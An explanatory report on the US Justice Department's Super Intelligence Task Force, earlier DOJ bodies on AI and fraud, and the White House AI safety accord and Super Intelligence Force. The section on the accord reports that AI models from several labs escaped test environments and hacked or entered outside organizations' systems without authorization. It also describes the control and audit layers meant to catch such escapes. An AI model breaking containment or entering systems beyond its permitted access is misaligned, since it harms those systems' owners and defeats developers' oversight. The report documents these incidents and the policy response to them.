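# The US Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force and Its Link to the White House Super Intelligence Force

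## The Justice Department and its AI enforcement before September 2026

The Super Intelligence Task Force is a group within the US Department of Justice, which announced it on November 5, 2026. It coordinates the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and is its main link to the White House Super Intelligence Force, as Dille reported in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (2026). President Trump had announced the Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, on October 4. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's official name for artificial intelligence. It does not mean AI that surpasses humans.)

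Federal prosecutors were charging people with smuggling AI hardware to China well before the Justice Department task force or the White House force existed, and government lawyers were already in court over state AI laws. The two groups worked from separate offices under separate orders.

### How the department works

The attorney general heads the department and answers to the president. The deputy attorney general is second in command and runs the department day to day. The associate attorney general ranks third and mostly oversees civil work. According to the Department of Justice (2026), Todd Blanche was attorney general and Stanley Woodward was associate attorney general in December 2026. Blanche had been deputy attorney general in January and acting attorney general by April.

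An associate deputy attorney general works for the deputy attorney general and is a different official from the associate attorney general. Colin McDonald was an associate deputy attorney general in January 2026 and oversaw the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration, among other duties, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Creates New National Fraud Division*.

Each of the Justice Department's divisions has its own field of law, and the National Security Division matters most for AI hardware. It is headed by an assistant attorney general, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, according to the department's 2027 budget summary. The division is small for the work it does. In the Department of Justice's *FY 2027 Performance Budget*, it asked Congress for $123 million and 325 positions, including 231 for attorneys. One of its sections handles counterintelligence and export control, a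 field that covers 88 federal statutes. Another handles cyberattacks that threaten national security.

Most federal criminal cases come from the 94 US attorneys' offices, each of which covers one federal court district. For specialized crimes, a US attorney's office often works with a Justice Department division. In March 2026, for example, prosecutors from the Southern District of New York and the National Security Division charged three men with conspiring to divert AI servers to China, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. The FBI and the Commerce Department investigated the case. Jay Clayton, who now chairs the Force, was the US attorney for the Southern District at the time.

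The server case was criminal. In a criminal case, prosecutors accuse a person or company of a crime defined by Congress, usually through a grand jury indictment, and must prove it beyond a reasonable doubt. A conviction can lead to prison, and the most serious charge against the three men carries up to 20 years. In a civil case, the government asks a judge for money or an order, the standard of proof is lower, and the losing side does not go to prison. A month after the server indictment, the department moved to join a civil suit against a Colorado AI law, asking the court to find the law unconstitutional.

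The same conduct can lead to both a criminal and a civil case. Someone who cheats a federal program, for example, may face criminal fraud charges and a civil suit under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money it paid on false claims. Neither kind of case requires a law specific to AI. The server indictment is based largely on export control law, and the Colorado suit on the Fourteenth Amendment.

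### What a task force can do

An internal task force is closer to a standing committee than to a new agency. The attorney general creates it by order or memorandum, gives it a purpose, and staffs it with existing department employees. It cannot create new crimes, which only Congress can do, and its members have only the legal powers of their own offices. The order or memorandum does not give it a budget, so any money it receives comes through an ordinary appropriation. For example, the department's 2027 request puts the resources for one existing group, Joint Task Force Vulcan, in the National Security Division's account.

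The department has set up a task force on technology before. In 2018 Attorney General Jeff Sessions ordered the creation of a Cyber-Digital Task Force to survey the department's work against cyber threats and find ways to improve it, according to the Department of Justice's *Attorney General Sessions Announces New Cybersecurity Task Force*. The arrangement did not change what counted as a computer crime. ExecutiveGov listed members from the US attorneys' offices, the FBI, the Marshals Service and the department's privacy and information offices, among others. The deputy attorney general could add members and form subcommittees. Sessions wanted a report by the end of June.

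The attorney general can create a task force by memorandum and can also end it. Task Force KleptoCapture had worked on sanctions and export restrictions against Russian officials and their allies. Attorney General Pamela Bondi disbanded it in February 2025, according to *In the ‘Strike Zone’* (2025), a New York Law Journal article by three lawyers at Pryor Cashman. The sanctions laws stayed in force, and prosecutors could still use them.

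A task force matters because it can change what officials pay attention to and how they usually work. It can bring together people who know export law and people who know fraud, stop two offices from pursuing the same company on conflicting theories, and give outsiders someone to call. These effects depend on who attends and how long the leadership stays interested, and a founding memorandum is poor evidence of either.

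### The Disruptive Technology Strike Force

The Justice and Commerce Departments created the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, the oldest of the relevant bodies, in February 2023, under President Biden. Its purpose was to keep sensitive American technology away from hostile governments, and the Department of Justice's *Justice and Commerce Departments Announce Creation of Disruptive Technology Strike Force* names China, Iran, Russia and North Korea. The technologies to protect included AI, supercomputing, quantum computing, advanced manufacturing equipment and the biosciences.

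The National Security Division led it together with Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes and administers export controls. The FBI, Homeland Security Investigations and 14 US attorneys' offices in 12 metropolitan regions joined them. The bureau can deny an export license or impose an administrative penalty by itself, but only the Justice Department can bring federal criminal charges, so investigators working together could use either approach or both.

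The Pryor Cashman lawyers counted 14 Strike Force cases in its first year, five more in September 2024, and at least 20 by September 2025. All concerned exports to China, Iran or Russia, with Russia the final destination in more than half. The goods ranged from microelectronics for drones to infrared sensors and stolen source code. AI was one of many technologies the Strike Force covered, and only as a potential export. Its remit did not include people who used AI models to run scams inside the United States.

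It is unclear whether the Strike Force still operates. The same lawyers wrote in September 2025 that it did, and the Department of Justice (2025) had credited it that April with coordinating a prosecution in Arizona. The server indictment of March 2026 looks like typical Strike Force work, since the National Security Division, the FBI and the Commerce bureau all took part, but the department did not mention the Strike Force when it announced the charges. The omission is weak evidence that the Strike Force has closed, but it does suggest that these offices could bring a large AI export case with or without the Strike Force label.

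### The AI Litigation Task Force

The department's first task force with AI in its name was set up to challenge state AI laws in court, not to fight crime. President Trump told the attorney general to create it in an executive order signed on December 11, 2025, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". According to *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, by the law firm Baker Botts, the order is based on the premise that a patchwork of state rules holds back innovation more than one light national standard would.

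The attorney general established the AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, 2026. Under its founding memorandum, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), the group's "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the president's policy. It may argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is overridden by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful.

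The group is a team for constitutional litigation. The attorney general or a designee chairs it, and the associate attorney general is vice chair. The other named members come from the offices of the deputy and associate attorneys general, the Civil Division, and the Office of the Solicitor General, which argues the government's cases in the Supreme Court. The original list includes no one from the National Security Division, the Criminal Division or the FBI, and no US attorneys, but the attorney general can add members.

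The memorandum also directs the group to consult four presidential advisers "from time to time" on the narrow question of which state laws deserve a challenge. They are the special advisor for AI and crypto, the president's assistants for science and for economic policy, and the White House counsel.

Creating the group did not suspend any state laws. According to Baker Botts, that would require the Commerce Department to identify a burdensome law and refer it, the Justice Department to go to court, and a judge to grant an order. Commerce's review of state laws was due by March 11, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

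The first case came in April, when the department moved to join an existing lawsuit as a party. Elon Musk's company xAI had sued on April 9 to block a Colorado law on "algorithmic discrimination". The law imposed disclosure, reporting and prevention duties on developers and users of algorithms for decisions such as mortgages, college admissions and hiring. In *Justice Department Intervenes in xAI lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), the department argued that Colorado was violating the guarantee of equal protection by making companies guard against unintended disparities by race or sex while exempting discrimination meant to advance diversity. That summary of the claim doesn't mention interstate commerce or federal preemption, the two grounds that the January memorandum spells out.

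The law firm Proskauer thought the intervention in the Colorado case was the government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the executive order (*Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*). It is less clear whether the AI Litigation Task Force was behind it. The heads of the Civil and Civil Rights Divisions spoke for the department in the announcement, which doesn't mention the task force. Axios asked whether the suit was part of the task force's work and got no immediate answer.

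Colorado had repealed its law by mid-July, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026), which left the constitutional argument unresolved. In August the department sided with xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, AI tools that turn pictures of people into fake nudes. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) describes the filing as a statement of interest, which lets the government give its views without becoming a party. The campaign against state laws was therefore still under way a few weeks before the events of September, and no known order has dissolved the task force. It is unclear how much of the campaign the task force itself ran.

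### The National Fraud Enforcement Division

The third body is a full division with its own prosecutors, and it does not focus on AI. It is relevant here because fraud is one of the most common crimes for which someone might use AI, and because the division's original design put it unusually close to the White House for a Justice Department office.

The Trump administration announced the division on January 8, 2026. Its mandate covers federal criminal and civil laws against fraud on government programs, businesses, nonprofits and private citizens, according to the Department of Justice's *About the National Fraud Enforcement Division*. Vice President J.D. Vance said that day that the new post would be "run out of the White House" under his and the president's supervision, according to the law firm Steptoe's *The DOJ’s New Division for National Fraud Enforcement*. Assistant attorneys general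 ordinarily report to the department's own leadership. *Trump Administration Rolls Out New DOJ Division for National Fraud Enforcement* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, called the plan unprecedented in the department's history.

How much of that plan survived is unclear. McDonald took office as the division's first head on April 1. On April 7, Blanche, then acting attorney general, issued the memorandum that set out how the division would operate. In late April, the department described the division as supporting a presidential anti-fraud task force under Vance, but did not say that the division's head reported to the president.

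Blanche's memorandum gave the division interim operational control of three existing components, according to Arnold & Porter's *A New Era for Fraud Prosecutions at DOJ* (2026). *DOJ Creates National Fraud Enforcement Division* lists them as the Criminal Division's Tax Section, its Health Care Fraud Unit, and its unit for market, government and consumer fraud. Mondaq reported in April that a later policy review would decide whether civil enforcement under the False Claims Act should move too.

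The division was operating by the middle of the year. Law360's *DOJ Envisions 'Full-Fledged Law Firm' To Combat Gov't Fraud* described the division as rapidly reshaping the department less than six months after its creation. The division's official description focuses on taxpayer money and public programs and does not mention AI.

### What fell between them

Suppose a gang uses an AI tool to clone voices and empty pensioners' bank accounts, then uses the same tool to talk its way into a defense contractor's network on behalf of a foreign government. A US attorney or the fraud division could take the first crime, and the National Security Division's cyber section the second. If the gang also shipped restricted chips abroad, the Strike Force would have an interest. None of these mandates made anyone responsible for noticing that the crimes involved the same tool, or for deciding whether the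 company that built it deserved a charge, a civil suit or no action. Officials may well have shared information informally, but nobody had orders to coordinate AI-related enforcement, criminal and civil, across the department.

Contact with the White House was just as piecemeal. The AI Litigation Task Force could talk to presidential advisers about state laws, the fraud division was tied to the vice president's anti-fraud effort, and the Strike Force dealt with the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies. When the White House turned to safety controls at AI companies in September 2026, none of the three had a mandate to speak for the Justice Department on the subject.

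## September and October 2026: the White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls for the most capable AI models. Trump also signed an executive order that day renaming AI in federal use. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reported that the order and the accord are separate documents. The executives signed only the accord. On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force.

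### The meeting and what led to it

Over the summer, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents in which their AI models had reached beyond their test environments. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet during evaluations and entered other organizations' systems without authorization, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The incidents were containment failures, because developers use test environments to keep a model away from outside systems while they measure what it can do.

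Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, called this the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far and described the accord as Washington's response to it. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

The chief executives of Google (Sundar Pichai), Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and Nvidia (Jensen Huang) signed the accord at the White House. Elon Musk signed for xAI, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the keynote at the company's developer conference that day. Microsoft, which also develops AI models, did not sign.

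Trump compared the accord to "a constitution" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", Basu reported. That morning, while unveiling an AI-powered website for federal services, he had said he would not "stifle" the technology.

### The four layers of control

The text of the accord fits on one page, with a second page for signatures. It covers companies that train and deploy frontier models, meaning the most capable models of the day. Mascellino describes four layers of controls and audits that these companies should establish:

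1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, both during training and after release. The monitoring should cover risks involving cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical threats. The company should also make sure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team that checks the controls.** This team finds out whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and whether the company has fixed the problems it found.
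3. **An independent outside auditor or evaluator.** Someone from outside the company assesses whether the controls work.
4. **Board oversight.** An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors. The committee also makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

If a company is testing a model that can write attack code and the model finds a way onto the internet, the internal controls should detect the escape and stop it. The checking team should already have tested whether the alarm goes off, and should confirm afterwards that engineers have closed the gap. The outside auditor should be able to tell whether the alarm and the tests work in practice. Directors should hear about the escape from several people, including some who do not work for the managers responsible for the model.

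Large public companies in the United States check their accounts in much the same way. Managers run the financial controls, internal auditors test them, an outside accounting firm audits the books, and a committee of independent directors hears from all of them. But in finance the law requires most of this, accountants work to published standards, and Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the audit firms. The AI accord had none of these supports when the companies signed it. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so the companies under audit would have a large part in deciding what counts as good controls.

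The accord deals more with how a company supervises its models than with which models it may build. As Mascellino describes them, the four layers set no level of danger at which a company must stop training or withhold a release. The auditors' reports go to the board committee, and Mascellino mentions no duty to publish the findings or send them to the government.

### "Morally binding"

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves.

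"Morally binding" is not a legal category, so a company that signed the accord and never hired an auditor would not have broken any law by that alone. It might still be liable under existing laws, depending on what it told the public or its investors. Consumer protection authorities can treat a broken public promise as deception, and shareholders can sue over misleading statements. The Justice Department also drew on the accord in its December guidance for companies.

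According to Mascellino, the signatories acknowledged in the accord that it may eventually make sense to codify its measures in laws or regulations, and the companies committed to the measures regardless. Basu called this reference vague but thought it left open the option of tougher federal rules. Neither account mentions a date for codification or an event that would trigger it.

Codifying the accord would require an act of Congress, or a regulation from an agency that Congress had already given the necessary authority. It would also require a change of emphasis from Trump, who had pushed back on calls for new AI safety rules. In September, he called on Congress to write the new name "Super Intelligence" into law and, on the same day, left the safety measures voluntary.

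### Objections and replies

The signatories and the administration disagreed about how much the accord had achieved. Amodei, whom Basu describes as the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, told reporters that it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership. Huang, sitting beside Trump, said that "safety is how trust is earned" and that trust and innovation did not conflict.

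Five weeks later, Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raised a more specific objection, arguing that the accord had a "giant loophole" and asking who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm that sells accredited AI assurance and so stands to gain if companies have to use accredited assessors.

The objection could still be right despite that interest. The accord requires the auditor to be independent, but Mascellino's summary gives no test of independence and no qualifications for the job. A company could meet the requirement as worded by hiring a firm with little experience of frontier models, or one that hopes to sell it other services. The company also pays the auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. Accounting firms have the same conflict, which is one reason Congress wanted someone to inspect them.

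Sacks and Huang spoke in September, before anyone had raised this objection. The closest thing to a reply came in December, when the White House announced dates for the audits.

### The order renaming AI

Trump proposed a new name for artificial intelligence at the United Nations General Assembly, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social media platform, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won with 65% of more than 50,000 votes. About a week after the speech, Trump ordered US agencies to use the new name. Stanciuc notes that the order cites no consultation other than the poll.

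The president's order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), is Executive Order 14434, according to Mills (2026) in *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence*. The White House attributed the change in terminology to the technology's progress, which it said represented "not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence". Giella (2026) quotes that passage and the order's main terms in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

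Every executive department and agency must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where it used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The change covers letters, public statements, web pages, reports and policy papers, but not the text of statutes. The attorney Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the rule applies "to the maximum extent permitted by law". Agencies do not have to rewrite existing regulations, contracts or historical documents, and Stanciuc also lists existing grants as exempt.

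The order defines Super Intelligence as "technologies and systems encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code. That section, reproduced in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, describes a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" in pursuit of objectives set by people. The system takes in information from machines and people, turns it into models by automated analysis, and uses the models to work out options.

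The definition sets no minimum level of ability. A bank's credit-scoring model would plausibly count as Super Intelligence because it makes predictions that influence decisions about people, and a video site's recommendation system would plausibly count because it makes recommendations. So would a frontier model that writes software for days without help. The order therefore changed very little in law. Dickey calls the immediate change linguistic and thinks the practical difficulty for companies will be managing two terms, since federal agencies will write "SI" while statutes, state laws and contracts still use "AI".

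The definition may be temporary. The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's assistant for science and technology, 60 days, until November 28, to propose legislative language on a federal definition of Super Intelligence and on possible changes to references to AI in existing statutes. It is unclear whether he met the deadline, and only Congress can change a statute.

The order probably explains the names of the Force and the Justice Department's task force, which came after it. The AI Litigation Task Force was created earlier, in January.

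### Super Intelligence and superintelligence

AI researchers and companies already used the word "superintelligence", usually written as one word. Definitions vary, but it typically refers to a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities. Guy Zidkia, chief executive of mylo AI, described it to Giella as "intelligence that surpasses the best human minds across virtually every field".

The difference between the two definitions matters most when someone proposes to restrict the technology. In the first week of December, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The ban would stop companies from building systems that outdo people at nearly everything if the word is used in the researchers' sense, but it would also cover the credit-scoring model under the order's definition. Warnings raise a similar problem. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI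 officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of superintelligence "1000x smarter" than people in every field. His warning doesn't make sense if it is applied to everything that federal agencies now call SI.

Trump has at times used the official name as though it described how powerful the systems are. On December 4, he said "Sometimes it might be too super" and added that "we have to be a little bit careful with that". He has also referred to people who still say "artificial intelligence" as "the enemy".

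Some officials have refused to follow the president. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed an order on September 30 that keeps state agencies using the term "artificial intelligence", whatever term the federal government uses. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted on December 1 that Congress would not adopt "SI" the following year, except for a frontier language model at or near superintelligence in the older sense. The president's order binds neither of them because it applies only to the federal executive branch.

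Within that branch, Giella found that officials had mostly complied but that both terms were still in use. The State Department calls Pax Silica, its program to strengthen the AI supply chain, a flagship effort on Super Intelligence, then uses "AI" four times later on the same web page. The Energy Department announced research awards to advance Super Intelligence for science, but half of the 12 Office of Science projects it listed have "AI" in their names. Some of this is unavoidable, because a project may have been named before the order.

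### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Force on social media on Sunday, October 4, and put Jay Clayton in charge. Clayton, a former US attorney in Manhattan, was already director of national intelligence, the official who oversees the US intelligence agencies, and he kept that post. His Senate confirmation hearing had taken place less than three months earlier.

The Associated Press report *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Fortune, 2026) names three other members. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice President J.D. Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

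| Member | Post | Main responsibilities of the post |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton (chair) | Director of national intelligence | Oversees the intelligence agencies |
| J.D. Vance | Vice president | Also leads the presidential anti-fraud task force |
| Scott Bessent | Treasury secretary | Federal finances, taxes and financial sanctions |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | Consumer protection and competition law |
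| Emil Michael | Chief technology officer of the Pentagon | Military research and technology |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Rules for the federal civilian workforce |

These are the members' ordinary jobs. Fortune reports that Clayton leads the Force but does not describe the other members' tasks within it. Michael might handle military uses and Kupor the use of AI by federal employees, but this is a guess. Ferguson stands out because his agency can investigate companies and take them to court over their treatment of consumers. He and Clayton also work under the legal limits of their own offices.

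Fortune's list includes nobody from the Justice Department, though Fortune did not present it as complete. If the department had no seat on the Force, it needed another way to take part. In November, it made its own task force the main link between the department and the Force.

The Force reports to Trump and to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its chair therefore has direct access to the president on AI, separate from Kratsios's access as science adviser. It is unclear how the two divide responsibility for AI.

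Trump said the Force's purpose is to coordinate the government's work on AI so that the country "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", and to protect the interests and improve the lives of all Americans. He said it would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

These aims can conflict, and the announcement did not rank them. For example, a rule that delays a risky model may protect the public but cause an American company to lose its lead. The list of people to consult extends well beyond national security, although the choice of an intelligence chief to lead the group might suggest that focus.

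### Its legal basis and powers

It is unclear whether the Force has a founding order, a charter, a staff or a budget. Fortune traces it to Trump's social media post and mentions none of these. By contrast, the White House issued the renaming order as a formal executive order with a definition, exemptions and a deadline. The AI Litigation Task Force also had a clearer start, with an executive order and a founding memorandum.

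A president can have his own officials meet and coordinate their work without a formal order, and the members could lend the Force staff from their own offices. The lack of a known charter matters more to outsiders, because a charter would normally tell them who belongs to the group, what it may decide, and when its work ends. Without one, a company that gets a call from the Force has little basis for judging whether it is hearing a request, settled government policy, or one official's opinion.

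The October announcement gave the Force tasks but no powers of its own, and it is unclear whether a later document has added any. Only Congress could authorize the Force to issue binding rules for AI companies or fine those that ignore it. Without that authority, its influence has to come from the president's backing and from what its members can do in their regular jobs. That influence could be considerable, because a request from a group that includes the head of the Federal Trade Commission and the Treasury secretary is hard to refuse, even when no law requires a company to agree.

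### From October to December 6

Some work attributed to the Force was the Justice Department's. Giella, for example, credits a "Super Intelligence Task Force" under Clayton with the compliance guidance of December 3. Clayton leads the White House Force, but the Justice Department's similarly named task force issued the guidance.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), published on December 6, reports that the White House says the companies will hire external auditors under the accord by December 31 to monitor the safety of their models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. It is not clear how much of this the Force itself arranged.

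The dates make it easier to hold the companies to the accord. Anyone can check in January whether Google or Meta has hired an auditor, provided the company says whom it chose. But a hiring deadline does not settle Desai's question about who makes sure the auditors are competent and independent. The companies are also due to hire their auditors before the January dates for the control standards, so the first auditors may have to start work before the companies have agreed what auditors should check for.

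## November 2026: the Justice Department task force and its role as link to the White House

The Justice Department announced its Super Intelligence Task Force, or DOJ-SITF, on Thursday, November 5, 2026, a month after Trump announced the White House Super Intelligence Force and two days after the midterm elections. The news release announcing the task force included statements from Attorney General Todd Blanche and the two officials who would lead it. *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), from the local Ohio outlet J News Network, follows the release closely and quotes all three.

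It is unclear whether Blanche also signed a founding memorandum. The AI Litigation Task Force began in January with a memorandum to all Department of Justice employees. Any description of the new group's mandate has to rely on the release, press reports, and officials' later statements.

### The mandate and the two aims

According to Dille, the group coordinates the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and serves as the department's "main link" to the Force. None of the department's earlier groups had orders to coordinate that enforcement.

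The department gave the task force two aims: to protect America's lead in AI from unlawful misuse of the technology, and to support innovation. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward said in the release that the effort would "promote innovation and prevent the misuse of Super Intelligence".

The first aim, protecting American AI, could mean keeping chips and model weights away from thieves and smugglers, or it could mean protecting the public from people who use AI to commit crimes. Blanche's statement fits the second meaning better. He promised to prosecute people who use SI to break the law, including those who target taxpayers, critical infrastructure or national security. A scam on pensioners does little damage to America's technological lead, except perhaps by turning the public against AI, so the crimes Blanche had in mind go well beyond the purpose stated in the release. His list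 is probably the better guide to what prosecutors will do.

The second aim is an odd one for prosecutors, who don't fund research or write technology policy. They can help American developers by prosecuting people who steal from them. They can also tell companies in advance how they will judge them, which is how Woodward described the department's compliance guidance in December. Or they can leave companies alone, but then the two aims may conflict. If a company released a model with weak safeguards and criminals used it to steal from bank accounts, charging the company might prevent more misuse, but it might also make other developers delay their products. The department did not say which aim should take priority.

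Despite its name, the task force covers AI in general, not only very powerful systems, because "Super Intelligence" is just the official term for AI. Readers abroad could easily miss this. Geekweek Interia's *USA chcą kontrolować superinteligencję. Jednostka do walki z przestępczością* (2026), a Polish report whose title begins "The USA wants to control superintelligence", described the group's task as prosecuting crimes connected with superintelligence. Polish readers had an extra reason for confusion because "SI" is the usual Polish abbreviation for artificial intelligence.

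### Whom the task force is after

The release lists three groups of people and organizations whose misuse of AI concerns the department:

- foreign states and the actors they sponsor
- transnational criminal organizations
- individuals or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct

A foreign intelligence service that uses an AI model to break into a power company's network belongs in the first group, and an international ring that clones voices to defraud families belongs in the second. The groups can overlap, since some governments hire criminal hackers and some criminals have official protection. This overlap is a reasonable argument for having one body examine all the groups.

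The third group, "other unlawful conduct," has no clear limit. It covers anyone who breaks a law while using AI, from a lone swindler to a large corporation. It could include the companies that build AI as well as their customers, and the release does not exempt them. That matters for incidents like the summer's containment failures. When a company's model enters someone else's computer system during a test, the intrusion may look like hacking, but prosecutors would still have to show that a person or the company had the state of mind the particular law requires. The release leaves open whether the task force would treat such an episode as a crime, a civil matter or an accident.

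### Risk reporting and internal controls

The most unusual part of the announcement came from Stephen Weiss, an associate deputy attorney general and the task force's other leader. He said the department had a responsibility to use its law enforcement tools not only to deter improper use of SI, as prosecutors ordinarily try to do, but also to "harden regular reporting on SI risk and response" and to make sure that companies have "vigorous internal controls so that SI technology behaves as intended".

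These last two aims go beyond ordinary prosecution. A prosecutor normally starts with a suspected offense and asks who committed it, while Weiss was describing how a company should run itself before anything has gone wrong. His language resembles that of the accord's first layer of controls, but the accord is voluntary.

The reporting aim also had a precedent at the White House, where the Force had begun work by mid-October and told AI labs to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Three weeks later, a Justice Department official named regular reporting as a goal of law enforcement. Weiss did not say who would have to report, to whom, how often, or under what law.

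On a modest reading, Weiss wanted to use the department's usual methods for banks and drug makers on AI companies. Prosecutors often settle corporate cases by agreeing not to pursue charges if the company repairs its controls and reports on its progress for a few years. They also consider a company's compliance program when deciding whether to charge it. Both practices begin with a possible violation of an existing law and encourage good controls without a new rule.

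The more ambitious reading is that the department would expect regular risk reports from AI companies in general, whether or not it suspected them of anything. That would be closer to regulation, and the department would need authority from Congress to make it compulsory. Weiss's word "ensure" fits this reading better, but his reference to tools "at our disposal" fits the modest one, since it suggests powers the department already has. His next public statement, in the Department of Justice release of December 3, was also softer. He said the public would be better protected when companies "scope agent authority, monitor impact in real time, and welcome independent testing". (To scope an agent's authority is to limit what an AI system can do on its own.) He presented these as steps for companies to take and mentioned no general duty to report. The modest reading therefore looks more likely,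 although a company that depends on the department's goodwill may feel it has little choice.

### What "main link" means

"Main link" is Dille's description. J News Network quotes Blanche as saying that the task force "will facilitate our partnership with SI Force Chair Jay Clayton". There is little other evidence of what the link involves.

The two descriptions are compatible but not identical. Calling the task force the main link implies that other, less important channels exist. Blanche could still call Clayton himself, for example, and the heads of the department's divisions could still deal with the White House on other business. A partnership suggests a closer relationship, in which both sides work toward common goals. Blanche named a person, Clayton, as the partner instead of an institution. Because Clayton is also director of national intelligence, a conversation with him might concern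 AI policy, an intelligence lead about foreign hackers, or both.

Neither phrase makes clear whether information would flow to the White House, from it, or both. The task force could pass the department's legal advice to the Force, so that officials planning a policy would know what existing law allows, and report crimes that prosecutors keep seeing. It could also carry the White House's priorities back to prosecutors, which would be normal for broad policy but much more sensitive for a particular company under investigation. The January memorandum named the presidential advisers the AI Litigation Task Force should consult and the question it should ask them. Blanche's November statement set no comparable limit on what the Super Intelligence Task Force could discuss with the White House.

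### The leaders and the members

Woodward and Weiss lead the task force together. The department's December release calls Weiss a co-chair, which presumably makes Woodward the other one.

Their posts fit the mandate reasonably well. Woodward's office mostly oversees civil work, while Weiss works for the deputy attorney general, whose responsibilities include criminal work. If they agree, together they can reach both civil lawyers and prosecutors.

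As associate attorney general, Woodward is also vice chair of the department's other AI group, the AI Litigation Task Force, according to MLex's *Bondi stands up AI Litigation Task Force at US DOJ* (2026). Unless that arrangement has changed, the same official helps direct both the campaign against state AI rules and the enforcement of federal law against people who misuse AI. This could help the department keep its positions consistent. It also gives one person responsibility for a good deal of AI law, and the campaign against state rules rests on the view that regulation is holding the industry back.

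The rest of the group's membership is less clear. J News Network's account of the release mentions no divisions, US attorneys or FBI representatives. The December release lists two components, the offices of the attorney general and the associate attorney general, but these are attached to the release and are probably not a membership list. They don't even include the deputy attorney general's office, where Weiss works. The National Security Division and the fraud division would be obvious members, but no known document confirms that either has joined.

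### Woodward's record

Woodward was already controversial when he took the job. He had been a defense lawyer for Trump's valet, and in May 2026 he signed a settlement between the president and the Internal Revenue Service that set up an "anti-weaponization fund" for people who said the justice system had been turned against them, according to Seidel, in *Controversial DOJ boss takes reins in tainted ‘Broadview Six’ case*. Campaign for Accountability's *Watchdog Files Bar Complaint Against Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward* (2026) announced that the group had asked Washington's disciplinary office for lawyers to investigate him over the settlement, which he alone had signed for the government. The complaint is an accusation, and it is unclear how the office responded.

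Seidel's main subject was a criminal case in Chicago, where prosecutors had accused six people, most of them active in local Democratic politics, of conspiring to impede a federal agent at a protest outside an immigration facility. The judge, April Perry, was considering a special prosecutor to investigate alleged government wrongdoing and had asked for records. Woodward filed a 12-page brief arguing that further proceedings "would not be appropriate". Two local prosecutors withdrew before he entered the case, and nobody from the local US attorney's office signed the brief. The case is unrelated to AI, but it shows that Woodward is willing to take over a matter from a US attorney's office himself, even a criminal one.

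He has done something similar with corporations. Five days after the task force's launch, CBS News' *You can't put a company in jail* (2026) reported that observers saw a pattern of Woodward intervening in pending criminal cases against companies and considered this unusual for someone in his post. One person who had heard him speak on the subject more than once told CBS News that "he openly shows disdain toward every corporate case", and had the impression that he "does not believe in prosecuting companies at all".

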